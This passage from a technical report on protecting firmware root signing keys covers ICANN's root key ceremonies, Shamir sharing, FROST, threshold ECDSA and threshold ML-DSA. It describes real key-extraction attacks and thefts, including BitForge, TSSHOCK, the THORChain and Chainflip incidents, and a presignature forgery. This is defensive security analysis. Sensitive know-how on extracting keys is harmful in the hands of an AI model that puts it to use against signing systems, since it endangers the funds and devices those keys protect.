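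The officers also rely on the laptop to display the same file that it sends for signing. ICANN publishes the laptop's operating system so that outsiders can examine it. In the public testimony *27th DNS Root Key Ceremony*, Kolkman (2016), an officer, describes taking one of the discs home and confirming that its hash matched the one from an earlier ceremony. Kolkman acknowledges not having reviewed the code itself. Kolkman also reports that the ceremony departed from its script once, when the team found that some USB drives it was supposed to reformat had never been formatted.

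Anyone can watch the ceremonies live. For the session of 12 November 2026, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) provides footage from three audit cameras, the script with the participants' annotations, the software and the logs. Outside auditors also examine the operation every year, as IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Document Management Procedure* (2025) explains.

### Drills, deposit boxes and a published PIN

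ICANN can use the key without the agreement of three officers, because IANA's policy requires each site to store everything needed to activate the modules, including the officers' cards. The officers take home only the keys to their deposit boxes. Kolkman explained in an earlier post for the Internet Society that, in an emergency, ICANN's staff would drill open the boxes, tear open the sealed bags and activate the module themselves. They would already know the cards' PINs, because the policy is public and sets every PIN to 11223344.

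Under the 2022 access rules, an administrator and a witness can enter the safe room together, and the two safe controllers know the combinations. If these four employees colluded and brought a drill, they could physically reach everything they needed, although they would still face guards, alarms and cameras.

Kolkman's post quotes a design target for the ceremonies: if 5% of the participants are dishonest, the chance that a group of them could compromise the key should be less than one in a million. By a rough calculation, the ceremonies meet this target only if a conspiracy needs the officers as well as the staff. Suppose two people at a site can fill each of the four staff roles, and a conspiracy needs one person from each. The chance that at least one of two people is dishonest is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, so the chance of finding a conspirator in all four roles is 0.0975⁴, about 1 in 11,000.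 If the conspiracy also needs three of the seven officers, the probability falls to about 1 in 3 million, because the chance that at least three are dishonest is 0.38%. If the staff can drill open the boxes, they don't need the officers, and the probability stays at 1 in 11,000.

Both figures assume that people turn dishonest independently of one another, which is doubtful for colleagues who share an employer and could receive the same order. The figures also leave out the chance of getting caught, which is mainly what the officers add. At each ceremony, the officers check that nobody has forced their boxes or opened their bags, and they can report publicly what they find. Kolkman described this auditing role as an important part of the ceremony, alongside the barrier to using the key.

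The 3-of-7 rule therefore guards against misuse by ICANN in much the same way as the procedural controls in the previous section, by making misuse conspicuous. But the discovery could come late, because the sites take turns hosting ceremonies. In 2026 the officers at Culpeper met on 30 April and not again until 12 November. If someone had drilled the boxes in May and kept the break-in out of the camera footage and logs, the officers might not have found out for six months.

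ICANN accepts this because it worries at least as much about being unable to sign. The officers are volunteers with no contractual duty to turn up. If five of a site's seven refused to come and there were no drill, that site couldn't sign, and if the other site was also out of action, parts of the internet would start to fail as the signatures expired. A chipmaker could decide differently about its firmware root key, since chips keep running without new signatures, and let each signer take their card home. Entrust gives similar advice for administrator cards, telling customers to store them away from the modules. The company itself then couldn't bypass the quorum, but it would have to accept that losing too many cards might lock it out of the key permanently.

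### What the ceremonies cost to run

The four root key ceremonies on the 2026 timetables total 18 hours. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026) lists five hours in El Segundo in February, when the team also introduced a backup module. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) lists four and a half hours in Culpeper in April, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) lists four hours in El Segundo in August. The November ceremony in Culpeper was scheduled for four and a half hours. With the minimum of nine people at each ceremony, the year's signing takes 162 person-hours.

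More people usually come, and some work takes place outside the main sessions. Filip (2023), one of the Culpeper officers, reports in the talk *Root Zone KSK ceremony* that 14 people attended for six hours in May 2022 and 19 for three and a half hours in April 2023, with scripts of 54 and 44 pages. In April 2026, staff held two more scripted and filmed sessions the day before the ceremony to maintain the safes. Testing a new module takes another session. Somebody also has to write each script, arrange the travel and keep the following day free in case something goes wrong. IANA's key manager, Foley (2025), announced the February 2026 ceremony nearly six months ahead.

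Appointing a new officer can take years. Filip became a candidate in November 2018, passed a background check, and joined the list of reserves in September 2019. In February 2020, ICANN chose Filip to replace a departing officer at the April ceremony, but the pandemic delayed Filip's first ceremony until May 2022.

Equipment and travel problems have both disrupted ceremonies. In February 2020, a faulty lock kept staff out of one of the El Segundo safes and delayed that quarter's ceremony by several days. If a safe won't open, the procedure is for staff to force it open in front of a witness, check the contents, and repair or replace the lock. The overlapping signatures and early scheduling helped in this case, because IANA aims to hold each ceremony at least 33 days before the quarter it covers.

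Two months later, the officers couldn't travel at all. Several sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN's staff and watched the April ceremony remotely. This was better than drilling, because each officer had at least consented. But the staff then had both the cards and the keys to the boxes, and the officers could check on them only by video.

The staff also signed for three quarters at once instead of one. IANA normally forbids signatures that expire more than 180 days ahead, but it had changed its rules that month to allow extra signatures in an emergency, with the agreement of senior management at both ICANN and Verisign. The operator keeps the extra signatures locked away until shortly before Verisign needs them. Signing ahead reduced the number of ceremonies over two years from the usual eight to four, going by Filip's slides, which list the April 2020 ceremony as the 41st and the May 2022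 ceremony as the 45th.

A chipmaker could copy most of this, but not the advance signing. ICANN knows roughly what it will need to sign next quarter, but a chipmaker can't sign a security fix until its engineers have written it, and by then attackers may already be exploiting the flaw. IANA requires only that the operator be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice. A firmware quorum might need to meet within a day or two, which is a reason to choose signers who live near the site or can take part remotely.

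### Replacing the modules and the key

ICANN and Verisign originally planned to replace the KSK every three years. The first replacement took effect in October 2018, a year late, because early data had suggested that many resolvers weren't ready. The next came eight years later. Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, attribute the delay first to the pandemic and then to the hardware. The team generated a new key in 2023, at the April ceremony that brought 19 people to Culpeper, but never put it into service because the manufacturer's support for the modules had ended and the key would have been in use for longer than they were.

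The operator then had to choose another manufacturer, test its modules and rewrite its procedures. The old policy required modules rated level 4, the highest level under the US standard FIPS 140-2. The current one also accepts modules rated level 3 under the newer FIPS 140-3, or still under review for that rating. More people are needed to set up the first module in a new group, at least 20 under the 2022 procedure, including all seven officers and all seven recovery shareholders. Couriers moving a key between the sites shouldn't travel together, and if anyone loses track of a package on the way, the operator has to treat the key as compromised and never use it.

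The team generated the replacement, KSK-2024, on the new modules in 2024 and published its public half in January 2025. Most resolvers began to trust it automatically after it had appeared in the root zone for 30 days under the old key's signature. For each quarter of the changeover, the staff signed several alternative sets of keys so they could postpone or reverse the change without calling everyone back. In November 2026 there were four sets.

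The new key replaced the old one on 11 October 2026. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, reports that ICANN announced four days later that the change had gone to plan, though it was investigating reports that some systems had been affected. The operator plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

ICANN could solve its hardware problem by switching to a new key because resolvers can receive one through a software update or from the network itself, but a chip whose fuses hold the hash of a single key can't accept a replacement. AI chips may well stay in use after the manufacturer of a hardware module has discontinued it, so a chipmaker needs to know, before burning the first fuse, how it would move its key to another manufacturer's modules. Any method of moving the key can also be used to copy it, so it needs a quorum at least as strong as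 the one for signing.

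## Threshold signatures: signing without assembling the key

A hardware module holds the whole key whenever it signs, so an attacker can get the key through a single flaw in the module or a poorly protected backup. Threshold signatures keep the key in pieces, even during signing. They build on a method for splitting secrets that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

### Shamir's secret sharing

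Suppose the secret is 5, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random number, here 3, and writes the line f(x) = 5 + 3x. All arithmetic is modulo 17, so only the remainder after dividing by 17 counts. The three people receive f(1) = 8, f(2) = 11 and f(3) = 14. Any two of these points determine the line, and therefore the secret, f(0).

To do so, each person multiplies their share by a Lagrange coefficient, a number that depends only on who is taking part. For person i, the coefficient λᵢ is the product of j/(j − i) over all the other participants j. Persons 1 and 2 have coefficients 2 and −1, and 2 × 8 − 11 = 5. Persons 2 and 3 have coefficients 3 and −2, and 3 × 11 − 2 × 14 = 5. Persons 1 and 3 divide by 2, which modulo 17 is the same as multiplying by 9, because 2 × 9 = 18 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 17. Their coefficients are 10 and 8, and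 10 × 8 + 8 × 14 = 192, which is 5 modulo 17.

Someone who has only the share 8 learns nothing about the secret. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 8, or 1 with a slope of 7, and so on through all 17 possibilities, each equally likely. Real schemes replace 17 with a prime number of about 76 digits. For an m-of-n quorum, the dealer uses a curve with m − 1 random coefficients instead of a line, because it takes m points to determine such a curve.

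This works well for storing a backup but poorly for controlling signing, because whoever controls the computer that rebuilds the key can keep a copy and later sign without the others. The signers would take that risk with every firmware release, since each one requires rebuilding the key.

### How FROST produces a signature

In the example, the secret is a weighted sum of the shares. If a signing formula uses the private key only in sums, each signer can apply their own share separately and somebody else can add up the results. The Schnorr formula works this way. In 2020, Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg published FROST, the best-documented way to split Schnorr signing among several signers. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (RFC 9591; Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) sets out the signing steps in detail.

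An ordinary Schnorr signer has a private number s and a public key PK = s·B, where B is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Multiplying B by a number is easy, but nobody has a practical way to work backwards from the result. To sign a file M, the signer picks a nonce r, a random number for one use only, and computes:

R = r·B

c = H(R, PK, M)

z = r + c·s

The signature is the pair (R, z), and anyone can check that z·B = R + c·PK. The nonce stops the signature from revealing s.

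In FROST, each signer i has a Shamir share sᵢ of the key. A coordinator, who needs no secrets, passes messages between the signers in two rounds:

1. Each signer picks two nonces, dᵢ and eᵢ, and sends the coordinator the commitments Dᵢ = dᵢ·B and Eᵢ = eᵢ·B.
2. The coordinator sends everyone the file and the full list of commitments.
3. Each signer computes a binding factor for every participant, ρᵢ = H(PK, M, list of commitments, i). The joint commitment is R, the sum of all the Dᵢ + ρᵢ·Eᵢ, and the challenge is c = H(R, PK, M) as before.
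4. Each signer sends back the response zᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢ·eᵢ + λᵢ·sᵢ·c and deletes both nonces.
5. The coordinator adds the responses to get z and publishes (R, z).

The weighted shares λᵢ·sᵢ add up to s, so z equals r + c·s for a joint nonce r that nobody ever calculated. Here is the arithmetic for signers 1 and 2 from the example above, with a challenge of 4 and arbitrary nonces:

| Modulo 17 | Signer 1 | Signer 2 | Sum |
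|---|---|---|---|
| Combined nonce, dᵢ + ρᵢ·eᵢ | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Weighted share times challenge, λᵢ·sᵢ·c | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| Response, zᵢ | 6 | 9 | 15 |

Someone who knew the whole key would compute 12 + 4 × 5 = 32, which also leaves 15.

The binding factors in FROST prevent an attack on earlier schemes. In that attack, a dishonest signer could open many signing sessions at once, choose commitments after seeing everyone else's, and combine the honest responses into a signature on a file that nobody had approved. In FROST, changing the file or any commitment changes every binding factor, so the signer can't combine responses from different sessions into a valid signature.

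Each response is an equation with three unknowns: the signer's two nonces and their key share. If a signer answered three requests with the same nonces, the coordinator could calculate the share. Connolly and colleagues forbid any reuse of nonces and have signers mix 32 fresh random bytes into each one.

If any signer who started a session disappears or sends a wrong response, the session fails and the coordinator has to start again with a different group. The coordinator can find out who sent a wrong response by checking each response against that signer's public share, PKᵢ = sᵢ·B.

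The finished signature passes the normal check for Ed25519, a common Schnorr-type scheme, so chips that already verify Ed25519 need no changes. But many chips use other schemes. Caliptra's conventional vendor keys, for example, use ECDSA, whose signing computation is much harder to split.

### Creating the key in pieces

The dealer in Shamir's scheme could keep a copy of the key, and no later test of the shares would reveal it.

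Distributed key generation does away with the dealer. Chainflip's *FROST Signature Scheme* describes how it works on Chainflip, a cryptocurrency exchange network whose validators, the computers that run it, jointly control its funds. Every participant acts as the dealer for a secret of their own, and everyone adds up the shares they receive. Suppose three signers pick these lines, again modulo 17:

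| Signer | Own line | Share for signer 1 | Share for signer 2 | Share for signer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + x | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 + 6x | 15 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 11 + 13x | 7 | 3 | 16 |
| Sum | 5 + 3x | 8 | 11 | 14 |

The sums are the same shares as before, but nobody has seen the 5. Each signer also publishes their own secret multiplied by B, and these points add up to the group's public key.

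A participant could try to sabotage the process by sending bad shares. To prevent this, participants publish commitments to their lines, and each recipient checks the share they receive against the sender's commitments. A recipient who gets a bad share can challenge the sender to reveal it publicly, and the ceremony stops if the sender can't produce a valid one. Chainflip's validators then make a test signature before using the new key to secure any money.

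The test should involve exactly m signers. One FROST-based library failed to check how many coefficients each participant had committed to, so a malicious participant could add some and silently raise the number of shares needed to sign. A test with all n signers might still have succeeded. A chipmaker relying on that test could burn the key's hash into its chips' fuses before discovering that m signers weren't enough.

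Distributed generation works only for a new key. If a chipmaker's root key already exists in a hardware module, somebody has to act as the dealer and split it. The company then has to destroy every module and backup that contained the original, and the other signers have to trust that it found them all.

### RSA is easy to split and ECDSA is not

An RSA signature is σ = xᵈ mod N, where x comes from the file's hash, d is the private key and N is part of the public key. Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so two signers whose pieces add up to d can each raise x to their own piece, then multiply the results mod N to get the signature. With a toy key of N = 33 and d = 7, and x = 5, pieces of 3 and 4 give 5³ mod 33 = 26 and 5⁴ mod 33 = 31. Their product mod 33 is 14, the same as 5⁷ mod 33. The public exponent is 3, and 14³ mod 33 is 5, which matches x, so the signature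 is valid.

Letting a quorum smaller than the whole group sign is harder, because Lagrange coefficients involve division, and dividing in the exponent requires a number that would reveal the private key. In 2000, Victor Shoup solved this by multiplying the coefficients by n!, which is 120 for five signers, to turn them into whole numbers, and then using the public exponent to remove the extra factor. Each signer sends a single message and doesn't need to communicate with the others. But the scheme relies on a dealer, and the alternative, generating an RSA key jointly, is slow and complicated.

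ECDSA is awkward because its formula multiplies two secrets together. The main part of a signature is (h + r·s)/k, where h is the file's hash, s is the private key, k is a secret nonce and r is a public number derived from it. Suppose two signers hold pieces of 1/k, a₁ and a₂, and pieces of the key, s₁ and s₂. The product they need is

(a₁ + a₂)(s₁ + s₂) = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + a₁s₂ + a₂s₁

Each signer can compute one of the first two terms alone, but each of the last two multiplies one signer's secret by the other's. The signers must turn each of these products into a sum of two parts, one for each signer, without revealing their secrets to each other. This conversion is the heavier form of multi-party computation that Schnorr signatures avoid.

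One method uses Paillier encryption, which allows limited arithmetic on encrypted numbers. THORChain, another exchange network, illustrates it with small numbers. Alice encrypts her secret, 4, and sends it to Bob. Bob multiplies the encrypted number by his own secret, 23, and adds a random mask of 11. Alice decrypts the result and gets 103, while Bob keeps −11. These add up to 92, which is 4 × 23, and neither has learned the other's secret. GG20, a widely used threshold ECDSA protocol from 2020, uses this method. Each participant must also supply zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a hidden number meets the protocol's conditions without revealing it.

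The DKLS family of protocols uses oblivious transfer instead, in which Bob offers two messages and Alice receives one of them without Bob learning which. For each binary digit of Alice's secret, Bob offers a random mask and the same mask plus a multiple of his secret, and Alice takes the one that matches her digit.

Both methods require an exchange between every pair of signers, so 12 signers need 66 pairs. The protocols also differ in how many rounds of messages a signature takes:

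| Protocol | Signature the chip checks | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Shoup's threshold RSA | RSA | 1 |
| FROST | Schnorr, including Ed25519 | 2 |
| DKLS, 2023 version | ECDSA | 3 |
| GG20 | ECDSA | 7 |

Based on its tests and early operation, Chainflip expected to make about one signature a second using FROST with a quorum of 100 out of 150. It also says its competitor THORChain sometimes let individual validators hold users' funds alone to avoid the delay of running GG20 with 36 other participants.

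Speed hardly matters for a firmware root key, which signs a few times per release, so a group of five could take a minute over each signature. But the licensing design that needs two billion signatures a day would have to produce about 23,000 a second. Small groups sign faster than Chainflip's, but this rate would still require an enormous number of machines exchanging messages all day.

### Refreshing the shares

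A root key may stay in use for a decade, so an attacker has time to steal one share this year and another the next. Proactive refresh changes all the shares without changing the key. The signers jointly generate a random line through the origin, and each adds the line's value at their own point to their share.

Suppose the line is 4x. The shares 8, 11 and 14 become 12, 2 and 9 modulo 17, which lie on the new line 5 + 7x. Signers 1 and 2 can still recover the secret, because 2 × 12 − 2 = 22, which is 5 modulo 17. But an attacker who stole signer 1's old share and signer 2's new one would get 2 × 8 − 2 = 14, which is wrong and reveals nothing. The attacker has to steal a full quorum of shares between one refresh and the next.

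Refreshing shares protects the key only if signers destroy their old ones. Under a 3-of-5 rule, an attacker who has two shares from last year needs only one more from the same period, which could come from a forgotten backup tape. Refreshing is also useless on a computer the attacker still controls, since the attacker can read the new share. Each machine therefore needs a clean installation before it takes part in a refresh.

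Refreshing shares doesn't help once an attacker has collected a full quorum, because the key stays the same. Chainflip and THORChain generate new keys every few days, which Chainflip says it does to limit how long stolen shares are useful. A chipmaker with one key hash in its fuses can refresh shares but can't replace the key.

### How implementations have failed

In 2023, two groups of researchers showed that one dishonest participant could steal the whole key from many threshold ECDSA systems, regardless of quorum size. The Vietnamese security firm Verichains extracted keys from popular wallets in one or two signing sessions, without the other participants noticing. Its TSSHOCK attacks exploited badly implemented zero-knowledge proofs. In one library, developers had cut a proof's repetitions from 128 to 1, so a false proof had a 50% chance of passing.

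The wallet company Fireblocks discovered the other set of attacks, BitForge. A Paillier key contains a number that should be the product of exactly two large primes. Many libraries never checked this, so a dishonest signer could use a number with many small prime factors and learn the remainder when a victim's secret is divided by each one. Enough remainders reveal the secret, just as 23 is the only number below 105 that leaves 2, 3 and 2 when divided by 3, 5 and 7. *Key-Extraction Attacks in Leading Wallets* (2023), the team's slides for a NIST workshop, counts 16 affected vendors or libraries and says the team extracted keys from two vendors' live systems. According to the news site Blockworks, extracting the key took 16 signatures on some systems and would have taken up to a billion on others.

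In August 2023, Binance released a version of its widely copied open-source library that makes participants prove their Paillier keys are well formed. Systems that avoid Paillier can be vulnerable too. A month later, Trail of Bits' *Don't overextend your Oblivious Transfer* (2023) described an attack on ECDSA systems that use oblivious transfer. A cheating participant deliberately risks failing a consistency check, and whether the check fails depends on a few bits of the victim's secret. If the system continues with the same setup after a failure, it leaks a little more each time, until the attacker has the key.

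A later case involved CGGMP21, a successor to GG20 with a proof of security. In *CGGMP21 Vulnerabilities Patched and Explained*, Varlakov of the wallet company Dfns says the published instructions left out one of the checks that the proof assumed. Developers who followed them could therefore expose their users to theft of the whole key. The 2024 revision of the CGGMP21 paper includes the missing check and several others.

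Varlakov also describes a forgery that matters for signing firmware. To save time, some systems prepare part of an ECDSA signature in advance, including the public number r. Suppose an attacker knows r and wants a signature on a malicious file with hash h. The attacker multiplies the nonce's public point by some number t, which gives a new value r′, and asks the signers to sign h′ = h·r/r′. If they return z, then z·r′/(r·t) is a valid signature on the malicious file, even though the signers never saw h. A signer who required the file and hashed it would refuse the request, because no known file has the hash h′, but a signer who accepted any hash would sign. Dfns's new library blocks this combination of features.

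#### The THORChain theft

On 15 May 2026, a thief took about $10 million from one of THORChain's vaults. THORChain normally needs about two-thirds of a vault's validators to sign, such as 12 of 18. The thief joined as a single validator and obtained the whole key.

Three flaws made this possible. THORChain's software tested Paillier keys only for prime factors below 1,000, so it missed the factors of the thief's key, which were 17 primes just above 65,536 and one enormous prime. A proof meant to stop participants from sending oversized numbers accepted 1 as a commitment. Because multiplying by 1 changes nothing, the proof no longer restricted what the thief sent. Honest validators also hid their random masks with numbers that were too small, so their proofs revealed the masks.

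The thief started a signing session, collected a remainder, deliberately made the session fail and let the others try again. THORChain counted 864 failures in two and a half days. The thief took a small penalty for each failure. The failures looked like ordinary faults, and nobody was tracking which validator caused them.

Binance had fixed two of these flaws in August 2023 and the third in 2024, but THORChain was running an older copy. Its team had decided that none of the flaws was urgent and preferred to work on replacing GG20. An attacker using only the malformed key would have had about a 1 in 131,000 chance of learning something in each session, and nobody had published a way to combine the flaws. The decision was reasonable on that evidence, and a chipmaker's engineers could easily make the same one. THORChain had also suspended its bug bounty six weeks earlier because its security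 team was spending too much time on low-quality, AI-generated reports.

#### The Chainflip theft

THORChain plans to move to DKLS or a Schnorr-based scheme, which would eliminate Paillier encryption. Chainflip was already using FROST when it lost about $12.6 million on 21 November 2026, with no known flaw in the cryptography.

The day before, someone had registered as a candidate validator. The candidate never joined the active group, but existing validators accept network connections from candidates. Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026) says the attacker appears to have used this access to exploit a memory flaw in a third-party networking library, run code on the validators' machines and copy their key shares. The attacker then signed the transfers without involving the network. The investigation isn't finished, so some details may change.

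The first theft came less than 20 hours after validators began accepting the connections. White notes in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* that Chainflip needed 100 of its 150 validators to sign and changed its key every three days. Neither precaution helped, because stealing 100 shares is hardly more difficult than stealing one if one flaw opens every machine, and the thief had taken most of the money before the next key change.

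Chainflip had new keys in place that morning, about an hour and forty minutes after the first theft. Three hours later, the thief used the old key to take another 10.48 bitcoin, according to Onchain Diary's *Chainflip*. Chainflip's *Bitcoin Vault Design* explains that the vault keeps older addresses usable after a key change so that late deposits aren't lost. A new key gives no protection while anything still accepts the old one, and a chip with a single fused hash will always accept the old one.

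### What it takes to run

Threshold signing is slower and more expensive than using a single hardware module. IPTF, an Ethereum task force on privacy for institutions, recommends against it where one module would address the same threats for less money. A chipmaker that chooses a 3-of-5 scheme must buy, secure and monitor five machines, preferably at five sites with different administrators. However, the signers can take part from wherever their machines are, while the officers who activate the DNS root key have to travel to a ceremony.

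Chainflip's validators sign around the clock, so their key shares have to be on computers connected to the internet. A firmware group can keep its machines switched off in safes and start them only for a release. FROST has only two rounds, so the signers could carry the messages between offline machines on memory sticks. Doing this for GG20's seven rounds would be tedious and could take a week if the signers were in different cities. In an emergency, at least three of the five signers have to get to their machines quickly, and an untested machine that has been off for six months may not start.

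**Patching.** Somebody has to follow the research, decide which fixes are urgent and update all five machines without leaving them on incompatible versions. A single administrator who can push updates to every machine can also push software that copies the shares. Each signer should therefore check and install updates independently, which is slower.

The flaws also keep recurring in slightly different forms. Practitioners have started a public catalogue of them, covering six kinds of mistake, from unchecked inputs to bad recovery after a failure. The announcement, zkSecurity's *Announcing mpcsec.org*, uses the THORChain theft as its opening example. According to NIST's project page, the final version of its first call for threshold schemes came out only in January 2026, so buyers can't yet rely on the kind of certification they expect for a hardware module.

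**Backups.** A backup of a share needs the same protection as the share, and signers have to destroy the backup after each refresh. Restoring a machine from a backup may also bring back nonces or half-prepared signatures that it has already used, and using them again can expose the key. Blockdaemon, which sells a threshold signing product, tells customers to delete half-prepared signatures before making a backup or when restoring one.

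Any quorum of signers can rebuild a lost share without revealing their own, so a group can manage with fewer backups. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the group can recover from losing two shares, but if it loses three and has no backups, it loses the key permanently.

**Replacing a signer.** When a signer leaves, the others can move the same key to a new group. Each member of a quorum splits their weighted share into pieces for the new members, who add up what they receive, as in distributed key generation. Moving the key takes as many people as signing does. If a hardware module is discontinued, the group can move to new equipment the same way, without ever assembling the key. RadFi's *FROST Multisig* describes a 3-of-5 group that can refresh, recover and replace shares this way. RadFi manages the signers' keys with an Amazon service for storing secrets. A chipmaker that did the same would have to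 keep the five shares in separate accounts so that no single administrator could read three of them.

The departing signer may keep a copy of the old share, so everyone else has to delete theirs, but they should first check that the new shares work. In February 2026, Trail of Bits found nine problems in one project's key generation and resharing software. One was that replacing every member at once produced invalid shares, so a group that deleted its old shares without testing the new ones would have lost its key.

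**Independent codebases.** The Chainflip theft suggests that differences between the signers' machines matter most. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a flaw in one piece of software can't expose the key if no more than two signers use it, so the group needs at least three separate implementations, running with different operating systems and networking libraries. FROST makes this feasible because RFC 9591 specifies the messages and includes data for testing implementations. Threshold ECDSA has many competing variants, and two libraries that are both described as following GG20 may be unable to sign together.

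A THORChain-style attack is harder to defend against, because the thief is already one of the signers. A dishonest signer with one share needs only two more, so two honest signers with the same flawed library would be enough. To be safe against both one dishonest signer and one flawed library, all five signers would have to use different implementations, which few companies would pay for. Even that wouldn't protect against a mistake in the protocol's published specification, like the one in CGGMP21, because five careful teams would all copy it. THORChain is considering a vault that requires signatures from two different kinds of cryptography, so that a thief would have to break both.

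## Splitting the post-quantum keys that sign firmware

FROST works with Ed25519, and other protocols can split RSA and ECDSA keys. But a large enough quantum computer could work out any of these private keys from its public key, so an attacker with such a computer wouldn't need to steal any shares. Nobody has built one yet, but an AI chip sold today might still be in use when somebody does. Storing only a hash of the public key in the chip's fuses wouldn't help, because every firmware release includes the full public key.

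Most organisations can wait until quantum computers are closer before they switch signature schemes, because a signature forged later can't affect a check that has already happened. But a chip's boot code is permanent, so a chipmaker has to choose a quantum-resistant scheme before production starts. The main candidates are ML-DSA, whose keys are hard to split among several signers, and hash-based schemes, whose keys are hard even to back up.

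### What US guidance says about firmware

The National Security Agency (NSA) sets the cryptographic rules for US national security systems, which include most systems run by the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Its current rules, CNSA 2.0, allow manufacturers to sign firmware with ML-DSA-87, the strongest version of NIST's main post-quantum signature standard. Manufacturers can also use LMS or XMSS, two hash-based schemes that the NSA approves only for signing software and firmware.

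Firmware signing has the earliest deadlines because it is hard to change later. According to the guide *CNSA 2.0*, vendors were supposed to prefer the new post-quantum algorithms by 2025 and must use them exclusively by 2030. New equipment for national security systems must support them from 1 January 2027. In *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements*, a presentation for the NSA, Stern (2026) told hardware makers that new products probably need a quantum-resistant signature at the root of trust, where secure boot begins.

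The NSA first encouraged the use of LMS and XMSS for firmware because certified products for them went on sale earlier. *New FAQ for CNSA 2.0* (Stern, 2024) confirmed that ML-DSA-87 was also acceptable.

On 2 December 2026, the NSA urged everyone who runs or supplies these systems to move faster. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that its advice includes identifying equipment that can't be patched. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote its warning that buying the wrong equipment now could "require costly hardware replacement".

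Other federal agencies also have deadlines. Matishak and Martin report that an executive order of June 2026 requires quantum-resistant signatures on the most important systems by 2031 and a complete changeover by 2035, although Otto gives 2030 for the changeover. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) tells agencies to remove as much of the risk as feasible by the end of 2030. Commercial data centres don't have to meet these deadlines, but a chipmaker that also sells to the government has good reason to use one design for all its customers.

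### How ML-DSA signs

ML-DSA resembles the Schnorr signatures that FROST splits, but its secrets are lists of small numbers. The public key is a table of numbers A and a list t = A·s₁ + s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are secret. If t were just A·s₁, anyone could find s₁ with ordinary algebra. Adding the small numbers in s₂ turns this into a lattice problem, which nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

To sign a file M, the signer picks a nonce y, also made of fairly small numbers, and computes:

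w = A·y

c = H(M, high part of w)

z = y + c·s₁

The high part is what remains after rounding, like the tens digit of a two-digit number. The chip receives c and z and computes A·z − c·t, which equals w − c·s₂. This is slightly different from w, but usually has the same high part, so the chip can hash it with the file and check that it gets c. (The real scheme also compresses t and sends a short hint to make up for that.)

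The signer has to discard some attempts. Suppose the numbers in y range from −10 to 10, and c·s₁ is −1, 0 or 1. A response of 11 is possible only if c·s₁ is 1, so publishing it would reveal part of the secret. If the signer discards every response above 9 or below −9, the remaining values are equally likely whatever the secret is. Schnorr signatures avoid this problem because their arithmetic wraps around like a clock, but ML-DSA is secure only if the response z stays small.

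The signer also discards attempts in which w − c·s₂ falls too close to a boundary where the tens digit changes. If w is 43 and c·s₂ is 2, the chip gets 41, and the tens digit is still 4. If w is 41, the chip gets 39 and rejects the signature because the tens digit has changed. Discarding these attempts also stops the signature from leaking s₂. Only about 20–25% of attempts pass all the tests.

### Why the tests are hard to run on shares

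A single signer can run these tests with little computation and delete the failed attempts. Signers with key shares can add up their pieces of z, much as in FROST, but they can't round their pieces of w separately and add the results. If three signers' pieces of w are 17, 12 and 14, their tens digits add up to 3, but the total is 43, with a tens digit of 4, so someone has to account for the carry.

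The signers can't publish their low digits, because *TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) shows that the combined low part from a single signature is enough to calculate the key. They can't publish a failed attempt either, because the failures are exactly the ones that depend on the secret. Instead, they have to use multi-party computation to compare hidden numbers with a limit, which takes several rounds of messages. At the security level the NSA requires, the test that involves s₂ covers 2,048 numbers on every attempt.

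Shamir's scheme adds another difficulty because its shares and Lagrange coefficients can be any number up to ML-DSA's modulus, about 8.4 million. A signer who multiplies one by the other gets a response far too large to pass the tests.

### Four designs compared

Mithril, Quorus, TALUS and a scheme that shares the nonce by Shamir's method all produce signatures that an unmodified ML-DSA verifier accepts.

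**Mithril** splits the key into short pieces. Under a 3-of-5 rule, there is one piece for each of the ten possible pairs of signers, and the three signers outside that pair each get a copy. Any two signers therefore lack one piece, but any three have all ten between them. Niot (2026) explains in *Mithril* that because the pieces are small, their sums are small too, so each signer can test their own response privately, with no joint computation. But every signer's response has to pass on the same attempt, and the number of pieces grows quickly, to more than 565 million for a 16-of-32 group. *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA up to 6 Parties*, by Niot, del Pino and colleagues, limits the design to six signers, which is enough for a 3-of-5 firmware group.

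**Quorus** uses multi-party computation to run the tests. This allows groups of any size and hides the nonce as well as ordinary ML-DSA does, but a signature takes at least 16 rounds.

**TALUS** avoids the joint test on s₂. The participants prepare nonces before they know which file they will sign, and keep only those whose low part is far enough from a boundary that no possible s₂ could move it across. Signing then takes one or two rounds. At the middle security level, 31.7% of nonces qualify and more than 99% of first signing attempts succeed.

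**The Shamir nonce scheme** comes from *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (Kao, 2026). The participants share the nonce in the same way as the key, and the coordinator applies the Lagrange coefficients only when combining their responses, so the large numbers cancel out. The scheme has three versions, which differ in who runs the test on s₂. It can be an enclave (a sealed-off part of a processor that is supposed to keep data secret even from the computer's owner), two servers working together, or the signers themselves.

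| Design | Rounds of messages | Group size | What has to be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mithril | 3 per attempt | Up to 6 | Fewer than m dishonest signers |
| Quorus | 16 to 29 | Any | An honest majority |
| TALUS with an enclave | 1 | Any | The enclave |
| TALUS without an enclave | 2, plus preparation | At least 2m − 1 | An honest majority |
| Shamir nonce with an enclave | 3, plus 1 in advance | Tested up to 32-of-45 | A dealer and the enclave |
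| Shamir nonce, run by the signers | 5, plus 1 in advance | Tested with more than 16 signers | A dealer, and two honest signers in each session |
| Shamir nonce with two servers | 2, with nonces ready in advance | Tested up to 32-of-45 | A dealer, and at least one honest server |

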